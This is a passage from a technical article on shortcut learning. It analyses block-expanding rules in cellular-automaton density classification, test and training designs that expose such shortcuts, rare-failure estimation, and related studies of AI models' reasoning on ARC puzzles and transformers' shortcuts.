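           step 9   1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The row keeps its six 1s through the first four steps. By then it has one pair of adjacent 1s and no adjacent 0s. The local majority rule then extends that pair by one cell on each side per step.

This is consistent with the theorem because the cells have to change rules at a time that depends on the ring size, and a single fixed rule table cannot make that change.

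Perrotin, Balbi and Ruivo (2024), in *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet*, changed other conditions. Their automaton updates the cells one at a time from left to right, and a cell can hold any of 16 extra symbols during the computation. On each trip round the ring, the automaton removes one 0 and one 1. When it finds only one of the two states on a trip, that state had the majority, and the automaton fills the ring with it. They proved that the method works at every size and also ran it on every input of up to 30 cells.

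In *Solving decision problems by distributed consensus with one-dimensional, binary, radius-2 cellular automata*, Ruivo, Balbi and colleagues (2025) searched all 2^32 rules of radius 2, treating mirror images and rules with 0 and 1 swapped as the same. They found 54,928 candidates that brought every row of 5 to 20 cells to all 0s or all 1s. The largest class, with 30,230 rules, only detects whether the row contains a 0, turning every row to all 0s unless it started as all 1s.

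A rule of that class determines exactly whether a row contains a 0. As a majority classifier, it is right about half the time on random rows, as a constant answer would be. Whether a rule has failed depends on which question the designer wanted it to answer, and the dispute about block expansion starts from the same issue.

### Is block expansion a defect?

The case for calling it one has four premises:

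1. The task is to find the majority, whatever the arrangement of the cells and the size of the ring.
2. A block-expanding rule's answer depends on whether the row contains a long enough block.
3. On large rings, nearly every random row with a density close to one half contains such a block, whichever state has the majority.
4. Other rules of the same radius stay well above chance on those rows.

If all four premises are true, block expansion fails at the task for a reason that does not apply to other available rules. The rule tables and space-time diagrams support premise 2, the run formula and the test scores support premise 3, and the scores of the particle rules and the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule establish premise 4. Premise 1 is about what the designers wanted, so no experiment on the rules can settle it.

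The rule's training score was fair, because a rule that is right on 90% of density-uniform rows of 149 cells will stay right on 90% of them. If someone needed a classifier for exactly those inputs, premise 1 would be false and block expansion would be an easy and adequate solution, though the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule would still make far fewer errors. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by three of the researchers behind the 2020 account, makes a similar point about the stars and moons. Position and shape both separate the training examples correctly, so there is no reason to expect a network to learn shape rather than position.

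But the Santa Fe group didn't want a classifier for density-uniform rows of 149 cells. They used those inputs to help the search and judged the finished rules on harder inputs and larger rings. In this case, the objection shifts the fault from the rule to the sample, because the search selected rules that scored well on inputs covering only part of the task.

Another possible defence is that no rule of this kind can satisfy premise 1 completely, as Land and Belew proved. If any departure from the intended computation counted as a defect, every possible rule would have one, and the word would be as unhelpful as a measure of shortcut bias that applies to every imperfect classifier. Premise 4 prevents this. The defence fails for a rule that scores close to chance on large rings when another rule with the same neighbourhood does much better.

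The objection that every finite rule is a heuristic is harder to answer. A particle rule also works from local patterns and gets some rows wrong because those patterns are misleading. The Gradient's article concedes that models always base their decisions on reduced information, and it calls failures through shortcut learning "the norm, not the exception".

The difference is how accuracy changes with more evidence, which a larger ring provides at a fixed density. As the ring grows, the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule becomes more accurate, whereas a detector of long blocks becomes less accurate on one side of the threshold.

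This comparison separates the clear cases but doesn't set a sharp boundary. A rule can compare regions at most sizes and still let an occasional block take over the ring. Whether to call that rule a poor approximation or a partial shortcut is a matter of degree.

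## Test sets that separate the shortcut from the intended computation

A test can distinguish block expansion from density classification only if it contains rows on which the two give different answers. For the idealised detector of seven or more 1s, the answers differ on about 8% of density-uniform rows of 149 cells. A tester can raise that share by choosing the density, the size of the ring or the arrangement of the cells, but each choice exposes only some errors.

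### Scores by density and by class

The detector's error rate rises from 8% to 38% on fair-coin rows. But a low score there doesn't identify a shortcut, because every imperfect rule makes more errors near a tie, including the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule. Fair-coin rows also don't reveal the errors that run detectors make on large rings at densities far from one half.

A single average can hide what a rule is doing. On 999 cells, the detector scores 0.51, which looks like guesswork. Splitting the score by the right answer gives 0.99 for rows with more 1s than 0s and 0.04 for the rest. The split needs no extra information, because the tester must already know the right answer for each row to score the rule.

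Scoring rules at separate densities takes little more computation than the standard test. Mitchell and colleagues tested rules on 500 rows near each of 21 densities, for a total of 10,500 rows per ring size, compared with 10,000 in the standard test. The score at each density is less precise, with a standard error that can reach 0.022 for 500 rows, compared with 0.005 for 10,000. It is still precise enough to reveal a density at which a rule is nearly always wrong, but it won't reveal an error that depends on a rare arrangement, because the rows at each density are random.

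### Other ring sizes

Larger rings reduced the accuracy of the evolved block-expanding rules to chance. Smaller rings take less computation and shift the errors to the other class. On 49 cells, only about one fair-coin row in six contains a run of seven 1s. The detector therefore correctly classifies under a third of the rows with more 1s and over 90% of the rows with more 0s, the reverse of its pattern on 999 cells. If a rule's errors move from one class to the other as the ring grows, the rule is probably responding to something whose frequency depends on ring size. This test would miss a clue that is equally common at every size.

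On a very small ring, a tester can eliminate sampling error by running every possible row. There are 8,192 rows of 13 cells, 32,768 of 15 cells and about 537 million of 29 cells. But a complete test on 13 cells would contain no example of the detector's most common error on 999 cells, which is to be misled by a run of seven 1s. On a ring of up to 13 cells, seven 1s are a majority, so a run of seven can't mislead it. The detector correctly classifies all 4,096 rows of 13 cells with more 0s, but only 417 of the 4,096 with more 1s. Misleading runs first become possible at 15 cells, where they occur in only 15 of the 32,768 rows.

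### Two built rows

A tester can write a row on which the clue and the right answer disagree, instead of waiting for sampling to produce one. Two rows of 149 cells show how wrong the detector can be.

The first input has seven adjacent 1s and 142 0s, a density of 7/149, or about 0.05. The detector still outputs "more 1s" because the input contains a run of seven 1s.

The second consists of 21 copies of 1111110 followed by 10. The number of 1s is 21 × 6 + 1 = 127, a density of 0.85. The last cell is a 0, so the runs at the two ends don't join when the ring closes, and the longest run has six 1s. The detector outputs "more 0s".

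The shortcut always gives the right answer on rows with fewer than seven 1s, which cannot contain a run of seven, and on rows with 128 or more, which must contain one.

Random sampling would almost never produce the first row. If density-uniform sampling makes every number of 1s from 0 to 149 equally likely, one row in 150 has seven 1s. There are about 2.8 × 10^11 ways to place seven 1s on the ring, and only 149 of them form a solid block. The chance per draw is

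149 / (150 × 2.8 × 10^11) ≈ 3.5 × 10^−12,

or about 1 in 280 billion. With fair coins it is 149/2^149, or about 2 × 10^−43. The 300 runs of the Santa Fe search drew about 3 million training rows in total, so the chance that even one of them was a lone block of seven 1s is about 1 in 100,000. A less exact match is also rare. Rows with at most 14 1s, at least seven of them adjacent, turn up about once in 46 million density-uniform draws.

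An evolved rule may respond differently from the idealised detector. The published 1-expanding rule does get the first row wrong, since it spreads the block until 1s fill the ring. On the second row, however, it reaches the right answer in five steps. These are the 17 cells around the place where the repeating pattern breaks:

```
step 0   01111110101111110
step 1   11111110001111111
step 2   11111101001111111
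step 3   11111110010111111
step 4   11111111110111111
step 5   11111111111111111
```

In the repeating part, every neighbourhood has six 1s and one 0. The rule table gives 1 for all such patterns, so the gaps close in a single step and leave one very long block. This is an extreme case of the "almost adjacent" blocks that Crutchfield and colleagues mentioned when describing the strategy.

| Row | Right answer | Idealised detector | Published 1-expanding rule | Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule |
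|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven adjacent 1s among 0s | More 0s | Wrong | Wrong, after about 145 steps | Right, after 11 steps |
| 21 copies of 1111110, then 10 | More 1s | Wrong | Right, after 5 steps | Right, after 2 steps |

A detector of eight or more 0s would get both rows right. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the second row would make it give the wrong answer, but swapping them in the first would leave a run of seven 0s, one too short to trigger it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger in advance therefore needs lone runs of many lengths, of both 0s and 1s.

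### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a rule fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
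|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A million successes on fair-coin rows would imply nothing about the rule's accuracy on rows with seven 1s.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more tests than bounding it. The relative error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the number of failures observed, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. If one input in 100,000 fails, observing 100 failures takes about 10 million runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) and *SCARCE* (2026) both give this figure for AI models, where each run of a large model costs money.

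Stratified sampling reduces the number of tests needed by dividing the inputs into groups, testing each group separately and weighting the results by each group's true share of the inputs. The detector is wrong on about 20% of density-uniform rows with densities between 0.3 and 0.7 but on only about 0.3% of the rest, so testing the rest adds little information. Putting 83% of the tests in the middle group, instead of its natural share of 40%, would give the same precision with half as many rows.

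Importance sampling also favours inputs that are likely to fail, but it does so input by input and corrects each result with a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(z) × P(z)/Q(z).

Here f(z) is 1 if the rule fails on input z and 0 otherwise, P(z) is the probability of drawing z in ordinary sampling, and Q(z) is its probability under the tester's own sampling. For example, a tester could draw half the test rows from those with at most 14 1s, at least seven of them adjacent. Such rows have a total probability of about 2.2 × 10^−8 in density-uniform sampling, so each failure among them counts as only 4.4 × 10^−8 of a failure. The detector gets all of them wrong, so the test exposes the error, and the estimate correctly adds only 2.2 × 10^−8 to the detector's failure rate.

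Both methods depend on a reasonable guess about where the failures are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines them to estimate the error rates of deployed classifiers. For a digit classifier that was wrong on 1% of inputs, the combination had about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling with 100 labelled images. On a breast cancer data set, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the classifier's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Adding groups made it more accurate than random sampling there, but made importance sampling less efficient on another data set.

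Kim and colleagues used a method that learns where a language model fails. They wrote arithmetic word problems as templates in which the names and numbers vary, giving about 100,000 versions of each template. The method starts by drawing every value with equal probability. After each round of tests, it makes the values from failed problems more likely, and after ten rounds it estimates the failure rate with the weights above. It also keeps drawing some problems in the ordinary way, so that no region goes untested.

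This worked because the failures were concentrated. On one template, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from problems with the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision, though for some templates it barely reduced the number. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar saving for harmful outputs, where estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly matched those from 10,000 plain samples.

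The method can't learn anything until it observes a failure, and until then it draws every value with equal probability, so it would almost never find the lone block of seven 1s. *SCARCE* describes an older technique, subset simulation, that approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, a chance of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps, each with a chance of 1 in 10. This requires a measure of how close an input is to failing. A language model's violations of a safety policy have no obvious measure of this kind, so *SCARCE* proposes learning one from data.

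### Checking the rule as well as the answer

The Santa Fe researchers identified block expansion by watching the rows change, which showed them how the rule reached its answers. Melanie Mitchell, one of those researchers, later helped run a similar check on AI models. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve puzzles and state the rule they had found.

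The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of digits, with one digit per colour. Members of the team sorted the stated rules into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. When four of them independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, pairs of sorters agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

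The table gives the results for models that could run Python code, with a medium allowance for reasoning. The last three columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
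| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Another 19% of the people's rules could not be classified, so the human figure could be higher. People also saw pictures instead of digits, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts with digits.

Some of the unintended rules resemble block expansion. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. This rule worked on all the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so exposing it would have required a new grid, such as one in which the bottom shape filled most of its box.

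A stated rule is weaker evidence than a rule table, because a model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of the cases they examined, so it is a reasonable guide but not proof of what the model did. The stated rules also varied between attempts. In a repeat with 48 test grids, just over half of the rules fell into the same category all three times.

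Scores based on answers alone can also be too low. When the models received pictures, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often misread the picture or failed to apply a rule it had described correctly.

The team also changed a feature that should make no difference, as a tester might change the size of the ring. They replaced the ten digits in a related set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, with symbols such as ! and ?. In two runs, the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. They concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits, which is plausible, although rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read for other reasons.

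*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extends these checks to newer models and tests each ARC-AGI-1 rule in five further ways: a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output to an input. Five models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 21% to 58%. Part of the drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one.

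To remove that effect, Beger and colleagues compared five different tests with five repetitions of the same kind of test, on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The varied tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated ones in 20.2%. When they left out the task of inventing examples, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%, so the evidence that varied tests expose more failures than repeated ones is weak.

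Using more test inputs per puzzle helps. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A test with a single grid per puzzle would have given the model full credit for many rules it couldn't apply reliably.

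### When a built test has clues of its own

A tester who builds inputs to defeat one shortcut may reward another. Suppose a test set contains only rows on which the run detector is wrong. A rule that always gives the opposite of the detector's answer would score 100% on it, but would be right on only about 8% of density-uniform rows.

The two built rows are also too easy to classify, because they are so far from a tie that almost any crude measure of density gets them right. If each row is rotated at random, a program that only reports the state of one fixed cell is right on 95% of the copies of the first row and 85% of the copies of the second.

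Balancing the test set solves both problems. The tester can draw random rows with 74 or 75 1s and sort them into four groups by whether they contain a run of seven 1s and whether 0s or 1s are in the majority. Nearly half of these rows contain such a run, so all four groups fill quickly. With equal numbers from each group, the detector and its opposite both score exactly 50%, and reading a single cell does barely better than chance. But balancing removes only the clues the tester thought of. A long run of 0s, for example, would still be weakly correlated with the answer.

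Trivial strategies provide a useful baseline. In one part of *PotARCin*, a model passed a puzzle only if it judged all five examples correctly. About 71% of the examples broke the rule, so a model that rejected everything would have passed 16% of the newly written puzzles. One of the five models tested, MiniMax M2.5, passed 14%. Beger and colleagues also found that models asked for a new example often produced the simplest one possible, which shows little about whether they had grasped the rule.

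Constructed test inputs can also be faulty or unfair. Mondorf and colleagues checked all their generated puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples didn't determine it. In *PotARCin*, the share of correct programs fell to about 3% when the test grids came from a generator that extended the rules further than the examples justified. Beger and colleagues therefore kept their own test grids close to the original examples. Density classification avoids this problem because the task defines the right answer for every row and every odd ring size.

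Even a valid row may fail to separate a shortcut from a good approximation. On a ring of 147 cells, 49 copies of 110 give a density of two thirds. The published 1-expanding rule shifts this pattern one cell to the left at every step and never finishes. The Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule also fails, because the third neighbour in each vote always has the same state as the cell itself, so no cell changes. A tester who ran only the evolved rule might blame block expansion for the failure. Testing the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule, which compares regions, on the same row would show that both rules fail on this repeating pattern.

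## Training inputs that stop the shortcut from paying

Rows that expose block expansion in a test would also lower its score if the search trained on them. The simplest way to get more of these rows is to train on fair-coin rows, where the shortcut makes far more errors. Crutchfield and colleagues ran the search with both fair-coin and density-uniform rows and preferred the density-uniform ones, because the search then found high-scoring rules in half as many generations. They made the same change to how they drew the initial rule tables, so the rows may account for only part of the speedup.

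### Easy rows early, hard rows late

Easy rows guide selection early in evolution. The better particle rule's block-expanding ancestor from generation 13 did well on density-uniform rows but beat a constant answer by only 0.013 on fair-coin rows. On a sample of 100 fair-coin rows, scores near one half have a standard deviation of 0.05, about four times that margin. If training had used only fair-coin rows, selection could hardly have distinguished this ancestor from a rule that always gives the same answer.

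From generation 18 on, the easy rows were of little further use, so it would make sense to start with easy rows and replace them with harder ones as the rules improve. But if the rows become hard too soon, there are no useful differences between rules to select on, and if they stay easy for too long, block-expanding rules take over the population.

Varying the ring size is another way to make training harder. Mitchell and colleagues planned to do this in 1993 because the search had fitted the block length to 149 cells, but the 300 runs reported in 1998 still trained only on that size. With density-uniform rows, a mixture of sizes would probably have made little difference. By the run formula, a detector of eight or more equal cells scores 0.90 on rings of 149 cells, 0.93 on 599 and 0.92 on 999. Its average of about 0.92 matches the score of the best detector on 149 cells alone, so selection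 could have kept the shortcut and lengthened the trigger by one cell. Larger rings greatly reduce the shortcut's score only when the rows are also close to a tie.

A designer can also keep fair-coin rows and guide the early search through the scoring. *Gene Expression Programming* did this by giving a bonus to any rule that correctly classified at least one row of each kind. The bonus equalled the number of rows in the sample, so a rule with two correct answers out of 25, one of each kind, scored 27 points. Each run made only 37,500 classifications, compared with about a million in a Santa Fe run, and one of seven runs produced a rule with a test score of 0.825.

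Building rules from logical functions may have helped the search as much as the bonus did. A second experiment, which found a slightly better rule, used only "if" and the majority of three inputs. Those two functions can express the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule in ten symbols, so the search needed only a short expression to produce a rule that compares regions.

### Letting the inputs evolve

Coevolution removes the need to plan when the training inputs should change. The program applies selection to a population of inputs as well as to the rules. A rule earns points for classifying inputs correctly, and an input earns points when a rule gets it wrong. Once block-expanding rules become common, inputs with misleading blocks should become common too, and the shortcut should no longer score well.

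*Coevolving Cellular Automata* (Paredis, 1997) applied this idea to density classification, mainly to illustrate how it can go wrong. One problem is that the rules and inputs can cycle endlessly. Suppose most rules turn every row to all 0s. Inputs with more 1s than 0s then earn points and soon fill the input population. A rule that turns every row to all 1s is now right every time, so such rules take over, and inputs with more 0s begin to earn points. Both populations keep changing, but the rules never improve on a constant answer.

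Researchers call these cycles Red Queen dynamics, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Pagie and Mitchell report in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* that coevolution on this task generally shows such cycles.

Inputs can also become too hard. Almost every rule is least reliable near a tie, so if an input earns the same reward for every failure it causes, selection pushes the inputs towards rows with 74 or 75 ones. Good and bad rules then get similar scores, which makes it hard to select the better rules. Training on fair-coin rows has the same drawback to a lesser degree.

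Paredis avoided the cycles by drawing the inputs at random instead of letting them evolve, but this also removed the pressure on whatever strategy the rules were using at the time.

In *Coevolutionary Learning*, Juillé and Pollack (1998) kept the pressure on the rules but changed how the inputs were scored. As Crutchfield and colleagues describe it, the program rewarded or penalised densities according to how much information they gave about which rules were better. A density at which every rule succeeds or every rule fails gives no such information. The inputs can therefore become harder only as some rules learn to classify them. More runs reached particle rules than with an ordinary genetic algorithm, and the best rules scored higher than any found without coevolution.

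Pagie and Mitchell used a different reward, which Pagie had developed earlier with Paulien Hogeweg. For an input with density ρ, it is

reward = 0 if the rule is right, and |ρ − ½| if the rule is wrong.

Inputs with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s now score very little. On 149 cells, a misclassified input with 74 1s scores 0.5/149, while one with seven 1s scores 67.5/149, or 135 times as much. The highest-scoring low-density input against a rule that spreads blocks of seven 1s is therefore seven adjacent 1s among 142 0s. Random sampling would almost never produce that input, but selection can build it one mutation at a time.

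They also placed both populations on a grid, where each rule was tested only on nearby inputs. In the earlier work with Hogeweg, good rules evolved when individuals stayed in place, but cycles occurred when the program kept mixing them across the grid. Different regions of a grid can hold different strategies, so the whole population is less likely to switch from one constant answer to the other.

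Another technique, resource sharing, gives a rule a higher score for solving an input that few other rules solve. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Werfel studied it in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*. For example, if each input is worth one point, split equally among the rules that solve it, an input solved by 50 rules gives each of them 0.02 points, while an input solved by two gives each 0.5. This reduces the value of easy inputs without changing the inputs themselves. When a search uses both resource sharing and coevolution, its success does not show that evolving the inputs was responsible.

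### Particle rules in 86 runs out of 100

Pagie and Mitchell's experiment is easier to interpret because the searches they compared differed only in where the inputs came from. Each search used a 30 by 30 grid with one rule and one 149-cell input at every site. The program scored each rule on the nine inputs at its own site and the eight surrounding ones, but scored each input only against the rule at the same site. Each run lasted 5,000 generations and used mutation but no crossover.

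The ordinary search drew fresh density-uniform inputs in each generation, while the coevolutionary search evolved its inputs cell by cell. A modified version evolved only the densities and drew a new random row for each density in every generation, so selection could make the inputs harder but could not build misleading blocks.

| Inputs | Runs that reached a particle rule, out of 100 | Average best test score in those runs |
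|---|---|---|
| Density-uniform, drawn at random | 2 | not reported |
| Evolving densities, random arrangement | 23 | 0.80 |
| Evolving rows | 86 | 0.76 |

All 300 runs found block-expanding rules at some point. The ordinary search's 2% is close to the 3% of the Santa Fe runs, although each of its runs made about 40 times as many classifications. More computing time alone evidently helps little when the inputs still reward the shortcut.

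The increase from 2 to 23 runs is a rough measure of what gradual hardening can achieve. In one typical run of the modified version, the densities became harder as the rules improved, and ended up clustered around 0.48 and 0.55. The further increase to 86 shows how much the arrangement of the cells matters, because a constructed row can make the clue point to the wrong answer every time, while changing the density only makes it less reliable.

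Pagie and Mitchell checked whether such rows evolved by counting "deceptive blocks". These are runs of seven or more equal cells in rows whose density makes such a run less than 1% likely to occur at random. By the run formula, a run of seven 1s counts only when the density is below about 0.26. Deceptive blocks were much more common among the inputs than expected by chance while block-expanding rules were the best in the population.

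Pagie and Mitchell also compared the rules' accuracy on evolved rows with their accuracy on random rows of the same densities. Once block expansion appeared, the rules did worse on the evolved rows for the rest of the run, even after particle rules had replaced the block-expanding ones. Five good particle rules from the last generation did better on rows from the block-expanding period than on random rows of the same densities, but much worse on rows from the particle period. Selection had first produced rows that worked against the shortcut, and later produced rows that exploited weaknesses in the particle rules.

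This continued pressure may make the particle rules less general. Those in the modified version scored higher, and Pagie and Mitchell suggest that random arrangements made them generalise better, while evolved rows fitted the rules to a narrow set of challenges. However, the averages come from different shares of the runs. If the 23 successful runs in the modified version were unusually lucky, a fair comparison would be with the best 23 of the 86, and the gap could shrink or disappear. A search could also switch from evolved rows to random ones once particle rules have appeared, which might combine the advantages of both.

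The high success rate may also be due to variety in the coevolving population, which kept constant-answer, block-expanding and particle rules side by side. The ordinary search lost its variety as soon as a better rule appeared. Pagie and Mitchell could not tell whether this variety helped or was a side effect. They also used only 149 cells, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules from either version of coevolution perform on larger rings.

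In earlier studies of the task, between 0% and 40% of runs reached particle rules. Two other studies reported very high shares, but they used far more computation.

### Record scores on 149 cells

The highest scores for radius-3 rules came from several kinds of search. Ferreira (2002), in *Discovery of the Boolean Functions to the Best Density-Classification Rules*, lists the rules in order of score, starting with the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule from 1978. Andre, Bennett and Koza beat its score in 1996 with genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of bit strings. Juillé and Pollack then coevolved two rules, which Ferreira lists at 0.851 and 0.860. Crutchfield and colleagues give 0.863 for the best coevolved rule and also report scores on larger rings. In 2001, gene expression programming reached about the same score as genetic programming.

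| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better particle rule from the Santa Fe runs | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| Genetic programming | 0.828 | 0.765 | 0.723 |
| Gene expression programming | 0.826 | not reported | not reported |
| Coevolution | 0.863 | 0.822 | 0.804 |

It is unclear whether genetic programming or gene expression programming produced the higher-scoring rule. *Gene Expression Programming* claims the higher score for its own rule, but it lists the genetic programming rule at 0.824 instead of 0.828. The difference between those two figures is about what chance would produce in a test of 10,000 rows.

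In 2007, *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* gave 0.86 as the best known score. Wolz and de Oliveira have since found a few thousand rules that beat the previous record (*Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*). Good rules are therefore much more common than one might infer from the nine successes in 300 Santa Fe runs.

Pagie and Mitchell put the range for block-expanding rules at 0.55 to 0.72 on 149 cells, so a rule that scores above 0.8 must use more than the presence of a block. But the score doesn't show what else the rule uses, or whether that works at other sizes. The genetic programming rule scores 0.012 higher than the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule on 149 cells but 0.034 lower on 999. At the larger size it also scores slightly below the Santa Fe particle rule, although its search made about 2,600 times as many classifications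 as a Santa Fe run. Part of its advantage on 149 cells was evidently specific to that size.

The coevolved rule is harder to judge. It has the highest score at every ring size in the table, but Crutchfield and colleagues wrote that its score falls faster with ring size than that of the hand-designed Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule, apparently because extra boundaries persist and keep the row from becoming uniform. Their figures support this only in part. Both rules lose 0.059 between 149 and 999 cells, but from 599 to 999 cells the coevolved rule loses 0.018 and the hand-designed rule 0.009, so the coevolved rule may well fall behind on still larger rings.

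To identify such a rule's strategy, someone has to watch the rows change, as the Santa Fe group did, because the strategy lies in how regions and boundaries develop over many steps. The rule table doesn't show this. Ferreira noted that one can learn little or nothing from the output bits of the two coevolved rules, and used gene expression programming to find logical formulas with nine linked parts that reproduce all 128 outputs of each. The formulas may be easier to study than a list of bits, but they also describe only one update of one cell.

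### Networks trained by gradient descent

The choice of training inputs also determines whether neural networks learn shortcuts or general methods. The recent studies below use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer updates its representation of every input item by combining information from other items. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly making small changes to all its weights in the direction that reduces the error on the training data.

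Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained small transformers to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. The training graphs had 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. Two-layer transformers got nearly all new graphs of this kind completely right, but failed on almost every graph made up of two separate chains or two separate cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other).

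The networks relied on the number of neighbours each node had. In typical random graphs, two nodes with many neighbours usually have a path between them, so the count is a good predictor. In a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes each, every node has nine neighbours, but 100 of the 190 pairs have no path between them.

The general method combines short paths into longer ones. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, each layer can join three stretches of path, so the range triples with every layer. They proved that a network with L layers can handle every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, and that one with no negative weights cannot handle all graphs beyond that range. Two layers therefore reach nine steps, which is the length of a ten-node chain, so the range of a two-layer network doesn't explain the failure on chains.

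When two connected nodes are more than nine steps apart, the general method can't find the path, but the neighbour count may still give the right answer, so gradient descent strengthens the count. When all connected nodes are within nine steps of each other, the general method works, and the count is weakened because it gives wrong answers for unconnected nodes with many neighbours. Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with longer paths and trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on the rest. It handled the chains correctly, and its results on cliques also improved.

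Training graphs that were too easy also caused problems. A one-layer network has a range of three steps, and it did best overall when the training graphs went up to exactly three. When they stopped at two, it failed on longer chains, and when they went up to four, it struggled to learn the general method. Including a small share of graphs beyond the range did no harm.

In both density classification and graph connectivity, the training inputs determine whether selection favours the shortcut, but the two tasks need opposite changes. Block expansion gets most of its score from easy rows, so using harder rows lowers its score. The neighbour count benefits from graphs that are too hard for the general method, so removing the hardest graphs reduces its advantage. Harder examples therefore don't discourage every shortcut. A designer has to work out which examples the shortcut gets right and which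 of those the intended computation can also handle.

Gradient descent and evolutionary search also move between strategies differently. Ye and colleagues split a network's weights into a part that follows paths and a part that uses neighbour counts. Both parts grew early in training, but later the path-following part grew while the other shrank. Because a network can hold both methods at once, gradient descent can shift gradually from one to the other. Some evolved rules, such as the generation-17 ancestor of the better particle rule, also mixed two strategies. But a rule table changes by whole bits, and most block-expanding rules had no sequence of small improvements that led to comparing regions.

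In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the shortcut gives the right answer on every training example. A special token, the trigger, appears twice in a sequence, and the network has to predict the token after the second trigger by copying the token after the first. The general mechanism, called an induction head, finds the first trigger and copies the token after it. In the training sequences, however, the filler before the first trigger was always as long as the filler between the token to be copied and the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each stretch, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the answer is always at position 5. A network can learn to copy from position 5 when it reaches position 9, without looking for the first trigger.

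Whether it does so depends on how varied the filler lengths are. Each length needs its own link between positions, while every sequence strengthens the same induction head. If q(ℓ) is the probability of filler length ℓ, the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the general mechanism is

R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ].

R is 1 when there is only one length, and about 0.27 when the lengths 3 to 8 are equally likely. Kawata and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the general mechanism when R is below one threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal stretches when R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, because the signal for the general mechanism is split among them. In experiments with a three-layer transformer and ordinary training, more varied lengths also improved results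 on unequal stretches, though the change was less abrupt.

Longer sequences also lower R, but they take more processing. For k triggers and a threshold of 1/k, the suitable mixture that needs the least processing uses lengths 1 to k, with probabilities proportional to length. The ratio q(ℓ)/ℓ is then the same for every length in the mixture, and R is exactly 1/k.

Variety made the shortcut harder to learn, but none of these training sequences contradicted it. The evolved rows in Pagie and Mitchell's experiment, by contrast, made block expansion give wrong answers. Variety alone probably wouldn't have the same effect on evolved cellular automata. Density-uniform rows are already varied, and a single trigger works across nearly all of them, so block expansion doesn't need a separate rule for each density.

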